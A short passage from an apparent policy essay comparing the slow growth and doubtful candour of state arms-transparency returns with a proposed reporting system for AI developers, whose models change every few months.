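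Reminders and training from an office of three or four people probably did a good deal to help many governments file their reports. If so, an office of that size should have an easier job with twenty AI companies.

Participation improved slowly, by seven returns a year between 2021 and 2024. At that rate, it would take more than ten years for all 74 states that filed nothing in 2024 to start filing. AI developers replace their models every few months, so if a reporting system for AI took decades to mature, its reports would describe technology that no longer mattered for most of that time.

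The growth also came mainly from states that had rarely or never filed, many of which have little to declare. It is not evidence that states with large defence programmes have become more candid, and nobody has shown that the returns are more complete or accurate than they were in the 1990s. Because the leading AI developers already publish reports, the rise in participation matters less for them than whether states' reports have become more candid.
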